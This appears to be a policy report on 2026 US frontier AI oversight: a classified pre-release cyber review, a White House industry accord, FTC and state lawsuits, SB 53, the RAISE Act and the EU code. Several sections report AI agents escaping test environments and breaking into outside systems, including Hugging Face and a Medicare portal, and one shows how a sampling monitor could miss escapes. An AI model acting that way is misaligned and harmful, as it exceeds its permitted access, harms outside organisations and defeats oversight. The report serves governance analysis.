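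Under the order, infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order also set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

The following timeline is for a hypothetical model that a company finishes on 1 March. The order sets only the 30-day maximum, and the other intervals are assumptions.

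| Date | What happens | What the order specifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company asks whether its unfinished model is covered | Companies may ask during development |
| 1 March | The company finishes the model, and officials measure its cyber abilities | No deadline for an answer |
| 11 March | The NSA director designates the model, and the company gives the government access | Access for up to 30 days |
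| 11 March to 10 April | Officials examine the model and agree on a list of partners with the company | No pass mark, and no way to settle a disagreement about partners |
| 10 April | The partners get the model and start repairing their own systems | No minimum or maximum period |
| 8 May | The company releases the model to the public | No date |

The 30 days end when partners get the model, although several summaries, including Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), describe them more loosely as the 30 days before release. In this example, the public waits 68 days after the company finishes the model, and the government's access accounts for fewer than half of them. The 30-day limit therefore doesn't cap the total delay, though a company might have spent some of that time on its own tests anyway.

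### Who decides?

The NSA director makes the designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. Officials had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when designing the procedure, but NIST has no named role in designating a model.

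The order is less clear about who examines a model after its designation. It gives access to "the Federal Government" as a whole and does not mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements with five developers. The NSA is probably better at judging whether a model could break into a well-defended network, since its own staff do similar work, but CAISI has more experience testing models for several kinds of danger.

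The order also leaves open what level of ability makes a model "covered". The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the order does not define the term, and Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasted the classified process with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on published ones and the questions might reveal flaws or methods that the NSA wants to keep to itself. These reasons apply less strongly to the threshold, and a small company that does not know roughly where the threshold lies cannot tell whether to ask for a review.

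The designation depends only on cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The order also doesn't restrict what a company does with a model internally, although some of the year's most serious incidents happened during training and testing.

The order does better on the four-part test than the 2023 White House promises in one respect, because an official, not the company, decides whether a model is covered. But it sets no condition under which a company must withhold a covered model. If the government found on day 29 that a model could disable a power grid, the company could release it to its partners on day 31 without breaking any term of the order. The order has no penalty for such a release or for refusing a review.

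### Why has the public not seen the framework?

On Monday 3 August 2026, the White House said that it had finished the framework on time. The Next Web reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Officials met company representatives the next day. According to an article republished by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would learn the details.

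The order does not require the framework to be secret. It classifies the benchmark but, as Axios noted, not the framework, which is supposed to contain the rules on confidentiality, insider risk and partners. The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about the plan to keep the framework private, so its reasons are uncertain. Officials may fear that describing the procedure would help outsiders guess the threshold, but that would justify removing some passages, hardly withholding the whole document.

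The secrecy affects several groups differently:

- **Smaller developers** may not know how to take part, or what officials would do with their model if they did.
- **Allied governments** do not know whether they count as trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that this was unclear. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.
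- **Developers of downloadable models** need to know whether the rules treat them differently, since they cannot withdraw a model after release. Officials discussed such models at the meetings, in which Nvidia staff took part, but Axios' sources gave no details.
- **Congress and the public** cannot check whether officials treat rival companies equally.

Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, noted that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI and how people use it. That potential influence makes the process harder to defend as a private arrangement between the government and a few firms. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would give a civilian-led body oversight of frontier AI, told Fortune that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

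The document was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare that day, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could disrupt the UK AI Security Institute's tests of American models.

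### Which developers have used it?

Google has made the clearest public statement. On 30 September 2026, it gave vetted cybersecurity specialists access to its Gemini 4 Argon model before the public. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that Google was voluntarily giving the US government early access. Riley's (2026) *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* described Google as taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release access process.

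Both reports draw on *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a company announcement in which Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such a capable model safely "requires a phased approach". Google is therefore the source of the claim that it took part, and neither report cites confirmation from the government.

As in the procedure, specialists got Argon first and the public later. The specialists belonged to Google's Fairwind Program, which had opened on 3 September with a smaller model and signed up more than 650 organisations. In a second post, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 13 October that Argon was available to everyone, 13 days after the specialists got it.

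This is good evidence that a large developer will cooperate, but weak evidence that the review changed anything. Google also said it was still strengthening safeguards against misuse, which is reason enough for a staged release. To judge the government's influence, outsiders would need to know whether the NSA had designated Argon a covered model, how long officials had it, what they found, and whether they helped choose any of the 650 organisations. Thousands of Google employees were already working with Argon when the specialists received it, which also illustrates the gap on internal use.

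### Is it licensing in practice?

The order contains a clause meant to rule out licensing. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section on frontier models may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at a liberal think tank, argues that the government has created a licensing system anyway. The argument, which Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out, does not depend on any single decision. It relies on a sequence:

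1. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public.
2. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch.
3. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.
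4. In August, officials finished a framework that the public could not read.

According to Conner, OpenAI agreed to the request knowing what had just happened to Anthropic, and every later developer knows it too. If a company cooperates because it fears losing its product, its cooperation is not really voluntary.

Commentators with quite different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the treatment of OpenAI showed whether the government was singling Anthropic out. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Fortune that the system looked likely to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's.

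The opposite reading is that a company may decline. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president cannot create a licence for AI models without an existing or new statute, that the order rests on neither, and that courts would stop officials who tried to impose a licence under it. The White House also denies that it licenses anything. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models, but a White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

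Just Security's legal point seems right, but it covers only what officials do under the order. Section 3(c) limits what "this section" authorises, and the Commerce Department's power over exports comes from elsewhere. The clause therefore did not strictly forbid the June action, although Conner calls the action a stark contradiction of it. That makes the clause a weaker protection than it looks. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer under pressure would have to sue under another law.

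Suing also takes time, and a frontier model can lose its lead within a few months. Suppose a company thinks that refusing a review might lead to a suspension of 120 days. If it cares only about delay, it should accept the 30-day review whenever it puts the chance of suspension above

30 ÷ 120 = 25%.

If the review runs alongside the company's own tests and adds only 10 days, the figure falls to about 8%. The government therefore rarely needs to threaten developers. As long as the review stays short, one suspension may be enough to make cooperation the sensible choice for every other developer.

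Conner's case is weaker on the framework itself, because the actions against Anthropic and OpenAI came before officials had finished it. Those actions show that the administration was willing to intervene in releases, but not that the August document requires its approval. Google's experience with Argon fits either reading, because outsiders can't tell whether a company is cooperating willingly or out of fear. The best test would be for a developer to openly refuse a review and then release a model with strong cyber abilities. The framework would look voluntary if the government did nothing, but few people would still believe it was voluntary if the government imposed export controls a week later.

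On the available evidence, the framework is voluntary in law, but a large developer would be taking a serious risk by refusing. Calling it "licensing" is still slightly misleading, because in some respects it gives companies less protection than a licensing law would. An applicant for a licence normally knows what standard to meet and can appeal against a refusal, but under this framework the threshold is classified and the procedure is unpublished.

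The lack of rules also creates opportunities for abuse. Conner gives the hypothetical example of officials making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while letting a rival release its own. Officials may not have tried anything like this, but secrecy would make either abuse hard to detect.

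### Proposals for a firmer system

Most of these critics do not want the government to stop examining models. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and proposes that Congress let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose the restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it.

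The order could make such a law easier to write. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that section 3 rules out mandatory licensing but creates what a mandatory system would need most, a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A general system would need tests for biological weapons and loss of control in addition to a test of hacking ability.

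In October, the Federation of American Scientists published its proposals for strengthening the order. They call for verifiable evidence, which would be hard to reconcile with the framework's secrecy. The government could keep the benchmark secret and still partly meet this call by publishing the procedure and naming each covered model once it is on sale.

Microsoft, one of the companies reported to be taking part, called for compulsory testing in December 2026. Its paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes a law requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release, alongside companies' own tests and independent assessments. Microsoft has an interest in such a law because large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. But a statute would have to settle in public questions that the order leaves to officials, including how long a review may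 take and whether a bad result can stop a release.

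## What did six companies agree with the White House in September 2026?

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their frontier models, check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have independent board members oversee the results. President Trump also signed the accord and made it public on Truth Social, unlike the testing framework that officials had finished eight weeks earlier, which was not published. The accord sets no condition for releasing a model and gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release.

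The document has one page of text and one of signatures. It has two titles, "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord. Both companies had joined the first White House commitments in 2023. Microsoft has since called for compulsory testing, so its missing signature doesn't necessarily mean it wanted weaker rules.

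### What led to the accord

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached beyond their environments during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

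OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, did the most to start the new safety debate. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball adds that, according to company emails, the executives had wanted faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

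Some company leaders, most prominently Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were also asking for a slower pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman joined them before the meeting. The accord does not slow development. Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Hadas Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported on 14 September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also discussed creating an industry standards body, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea.

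Zuckerberg then drafted the accord, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from a conversation with the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before the lunch. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

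In the accord, the companies agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but they do not create a standards body. On that point, the accord looks closer to Zuckerberg's reported position than to what the other three companies had been discussing.

### The four layers

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the accord's main provisions. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

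1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
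3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. **An independent committee of the board.** The committee receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The reporting lines are sensible because the committee hears separately from the people who run the controls and the people who check them, so a manager who wants to launch quickly would find it harder to suppress bad news. At OpenAI, for example, a warning from security staff might have reached board members even if executives had dismissed it.

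The promise about hacking is the strongest in the text because it concerns what models do, while most of the others concern procedures. It also covers training, so it applies to incidents like those of the summer, unlike the 2023 promise on testing public releases. Its wording is broad enough to include behaviour short of hacking. In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, which could well count as accessing a system in an unintended way.

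### What the auditor would check

The auditor's question is whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company builds a monitor to catch agents that leave their test environment, and sets it to examine a random 10% of test runs. An auditor confirms that it examines 10% and catches every escape in those runs. The control is operating as intended. But if agents escape in five runs, the chance that the monitor misses all five is

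0.9^5 ≈ 59%.

A good auditor would probably point this out, but under the accord's wording, the auditor's task is to assess whether the control works as designed, so a weak design could pass.

The third layer also leaves "independent" undefined. The company could choose an organisation that gets most of its income from the company, employs the company's former staff or expects to win other work from the company. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted that the pact names no auditors. "Auditor or evaluator" could also cover different kinds of work. An accounting firm might check records and interview staff, while an organisation such as METR might test the model itself. OpenAI already had METR and three other organisations examining its models from inside the company by November, so it might satisfy this layer without hiring anyone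 new.

The accord's four layers resemble the way large public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. Those companies also pay their outside auditors, so an audit can have value even when the audited company pays for it. But financial auditors follow accounting rules that their client did not write, publish an opinion that investors can read, and in the United States answer to a regulator. The accord has no common rules, published opinion or regulator. Even with these safeguards, financial audits can fail, as when Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001.

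### The task force and its deadlines

The accord had no timetable at first. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Five days earlier, Trump had left the FTC off a list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI.

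The visa incident prompted the task force's first action, Ashley Gold reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). By mid-October the task force had adopted a charter, and Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that it was telling companies to report incidents. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Incident reports could give the government information that goes only to the board under the accord's four layers.

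On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on the following dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX took part for xAI.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
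| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to review whether it is complying |

These dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January, anyone can ask a company for its auditor's name and its roadmap, and refusing would embarrass the company.

The commitments also leave much unspecified. The companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts immediately may have little to check against. The standards are internal, so one company's minimum could be much lower than another's. The companies only aim to hold the board meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then release several models before the first audit report arrives.

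### Applying the four-part test

The accord does fairly well on coverage, the first part of the test. It applies during training as well as deployment, and its signatories include most of the leading American developers. However, the four layers do not specify how capable a model must be to count as "frontier", and they do not bind Microsoft, Amazon or any foreign developer.

It fails the second part because it has no condition for withholding a model. The closest it comes is the duty to fix problems, which a company could read as a reason to delay a launch. But the four layers don't require the company to finish fixing them before launching.

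OpenAI paused training after a research model reached the internet, and ended the pause two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord in September 2026. The accord would have required OpenAI to monitor the model, check the repair and report to board members, but would have allowed it to continue training throughout.

On the third part, the auditor is an outsider but judges the controls, not whether a model is safe enough to release. The board committee may have more influence, since directors can overrule executives if the company's rules allow it. But even directors who are independent of management are still part of the company.

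The accord sets no penalty, so it also fails the fourth part. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", even after the companies had agreed to the dates. The task force's warning about responsibility might worry companies after the June export controls on Anthropic's models, but the companies cannot know what would trigger a similar response.

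The accord is narrower than the 2023 White House commitments but more specific about who inside a company is responsible.

| | 2023 White House commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies at first, sixteen by July 2024 | Six companies, of which only xAI had not joined in 2023 |
| Subjects | Testing, security, watermarking, public reports, research and more | Controls on frontier models, and checks on those controls |
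| Stage covered | Public releases, for testing and reporting | Training and deployment |
| Outside check | Independent experts help with testing | Independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Responsibility inside the company | No particular body | Internal team and independent board committee |
| Reports | To the public, on significant new models | To the board committee |
| Deadlines | None | None at first, then December 2026 and January 2027 |
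| Condition for release | None | None |
| Penalty | None | None |

The change in reporting is worse for outsiders. The public could see whether a company had published the report it promised in 2023. An auditor's report under the accord could reveal far more, but the company may keep it private. The five companies that signed both texts have not withdrawn their older promises, so the accord should add to those promises rather than replace them.

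### Self-policing or law?

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Vice President JD Vance defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

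Trump also gave a practical reason for self-policing, saying that models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. This is a reasonable objection to occasional visits by inspectors without technical training. But the accord itself relies on outsiders to examine the companies' controls, and the American and British testing institutes already examine models before release.

The libertarian Cato Institute was more measured. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the framework a positive step in many ways and saw a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

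The best argument for self-regulation is speed. Zuckerberg and the others went from an idea to a signed text in about a week, and the last agreed deadline falls about four months after the signing. An international standard often takes about three years. Congress is at an impasse, and Johnson told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House report on AI.

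However, competitors are unlikely to agree within a week on a text that requires much of any of them. Zuckerberg described this one as an accord that "the whole industry could come to". Amodei had asked for a slowdown and Zuckerberg had opposed a standards body, but both could sign the text, partly because it required neither a slowdown nor a standards body.

Critics want measures with legal force. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harms, since the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. Liability would make a developer pay for at least some of the damage its models cause, giving it a financial reason to hold back a dangerous model even if no rule required it to. But courts normally act after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale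 that frontier safety frameworks describe. Duball also points out that it is hard to work out who is liable without concrete rules.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety hoped, in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, that the first round of voluntary commitments would set the stage for binding measures. Three years later, Amodei and Zuckerberg both called another voluntary agreement "a start".

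The signatories acknowledge in the accord that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. A law that only copied the four layers would force companies to hire auditors and set up board committees, but it would still let them release a model that the auditors considered dangerous. Congress would have to add a condition for release to prevent that.

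## When can a voluntary promise be enforced?

A voluntary promise can become enforceable if breaking it misleads customers or investors, if a law requires the company to follow its own policy, or if the company writes the promise into a contract. State attorneys general, federal officials and private groups all used or explored these routes against AI developers in 2026. Most of the cases are months old, so courts have had little chance to decide the legal consequences of breaking a safety promise.

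### Deception law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, the law firm Kelley Drye argued that the FTC could use this law to enforce the promises AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Senior people from each company had affirmed the promises in public, and some companies repeated them on their websites.

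The FTC has enforced other voluntary promises. It brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Companies could choose whether to join, but any claim that they complied had to be true.

In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) explained what it has to show:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead. The FTC need not prove that it actually misled anyone.
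2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably.
3. It is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC generally treats claims about safety as material.

If a company that made the 2023 promise on red-teaming released a new flagship model without red-teaming it, the FTC would have a fairly good case, since the promise was specific and a customer could reasonably have relied on it. If the company instead halved its research on societal risks, the FTC would struggle to show that its promise was false, because it promised only to "prioritize" this research. Kelley Drye points out that the FTC considers a statement's overall impression on an ordinary person, regardless of how a contracts lawyer might read it. That helps the FTC when fine print undercuts a bold claim, but not when the promise committed the company to little.

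A company can also avoid a charge of deception by openly dropping a promise before acting against it. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was dropping its promise to pause, so anyone who became a customer later could hardly claim to have relied on it. The penalty for deception is also weak, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It normally obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates the order.

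The FTC's recent AI cases have mostly concerned small companies and false claims about products. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes an order against Workado, which allegedly exaggerated the accuracy of its AI-text detector, and a proposed $18 million judgment against Air AI over claims about earnings and refunds. None of the cases in this review, which runs to August 2026, concerns a promise about the safety of a frontier model.

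The FTC has also become less willing to hold developers responsible for what their users might do. The AI Action Plan directed the agency to review past orders and investigations that might burden innovation. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, because the possibility of misuse did not make the tool illegal. A company's own promises now matter more, since false statements are among the few things the current FTC is clearly prepared to punish.

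The FTC may now bring a case about frontier safety. On 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord, the agency confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It had opened the investigation that summer. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, asking for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. It also planned to make senior executives testify. The FTC could compare the marketing with the internal documents to find out whether the companies did what they told customers they were doing.

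The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the task force that set deadlines for the accord. A company that falsely claims in public to have met those deadlines would be making that claim to an official who can open a case about it. This gives the accord slightly more force than its text alone provides.

### Lawsuits by the states

States have their own deception laws, much like section 5, and have moved faster than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, accusing them of hiding serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

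California's suit, filed on 16 November, comes closest to enforcing a promise about frontier safety. It concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, which allegedly involved about 700 OpenAI agents and lasted two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments with constant oversight, but failed to follow its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reported an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators after disclosing only 27 publicly. The state still has to prove its case. OpenAI says it is isolating its tests better, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring.

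California is relying on two older laws. Under its Unfair Competition Law, it can seek $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on how the court counts. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted the people who received a misleading statement. With a million of them, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

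California also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by the community. This claim does not depend on any promise, so it could succeed even if the court thought OpenAI's assurances were too vague to be deceptive. The state wants an order to stop the alleged practices. Such an order could restrict how OpenAI tests and develops models, which would probably matter more to the company than the fine.

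California also had more direct leverage over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico story, reports that the company needed the attorney general's clearance to restructure in 2025 and signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Delaware's attorney general, who also reviewed the restructuring, said that the committee could halt a release. The committee is part of OpenAI, so it does not provide outside review, but OpenAI cannot abolish it simply by rewriting a policy. Governments rarely have this leverage, because most developers do not need their permission to reorganise.

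### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes it a legal duty for a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework, according to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses its risk thresholds, and how it considers those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, is similar.

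| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Who must publish and follow a framework | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

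Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three states rely on companies to design their own safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach, arguing that companies have much of the expertise and that the information they must disclose will help governments write better rules later.

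If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above some risk threshold, SB 53 makes that promise enforceable, but the law does not set a threshold itself or require companies to make such a promise. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and calls for developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

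This gives companies a reason to promise very little in their frameworks. They can also change the frameworks later. A developer has 30 days after a significant change to publish the new version and the reasons for the change, so the public may learn about a weaker rule only after the developer has begun using it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also keep separate voluntary policies, and could argue that California's SB 53 requires them to follow only the frameworks they wrote to comply with it. The state could respond that SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. But it would then have to prove that a statement was misleading, which is harder than showing that a company broke a rule in its framework.

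The maximum penalty is small. Even a company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns $1 million in

$1 million ÷ ($500 million ÷ 8,760 hours) ≈ 17.5 hours.

Several violations would cost more, but a developer thinking only about money might still prefer the fine to a month's delay. Publicity about a finding that it broke a safety law may hurt the developer more than the fine.

The watchdog group The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least twice. In February 2026, it said OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI rejected this, arguing that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). In September, The Midas Project said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments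 it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a watchdog cannot sue for them.

The Hugging Face attack exposed another gap, because California's SB 53 did not cover it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 generally treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. The agents gained access to five customer datasets at Hugging Face, which was serious but did not injure anyone. That probably helps explain why California sued under older laws. In August, OpenAI, which had previously opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks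 California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump wants a single national standard for AI. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs either a court ruling or an act of Congress. The White House asked Congress to pass a law in March 2026, but it has not done so.

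The order also directed the FTC to explain how section 5 conflicts with state laws that require AI models to alter accurate outputs, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). In a proposed statement published on 1 July, the FTC argues that a model that distorts the truth deceives consumers, so a state that requires the distortion is requiring what federal law forbids. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) warned that this could leave companies uncertain about their duties until a court tests the theory.

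The theory is a poor fit for SB 53 and the RAISE Act because they require companies to publish safety policies, follow them and report incidents, and none of these requirements makes a model's answers less accurate. A new federal statute is a greater threat to both laws than this theory is.

### The EU's code of practice

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

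*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, and asks a developer to do the following before release:

- examine at least four kinds of risk, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation;
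- test the model and, in most cases, let qualified independent evaluators test it too;
- decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable, using criteria it set in advance and a margin for error;
- send the European Commission a report on the model and the reasons for releasing it.

A developer that signs this chapter agrees to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk itself, as in the Seoul commitments, but in Europe a regulator receives its reasoning and can dispute it.

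Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta must still follow the law even though it refused to sign the code. A company that does not sign has to show another way that it meets the same duties, and can expect more questions from the Commission. Signatories can demonstrate compliance more simply, and the Commission can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Breaking the code is not automatically illegal, but a signatory would find it awkward to claim that it had managed its risks properly after ignoring the method it had chosen.

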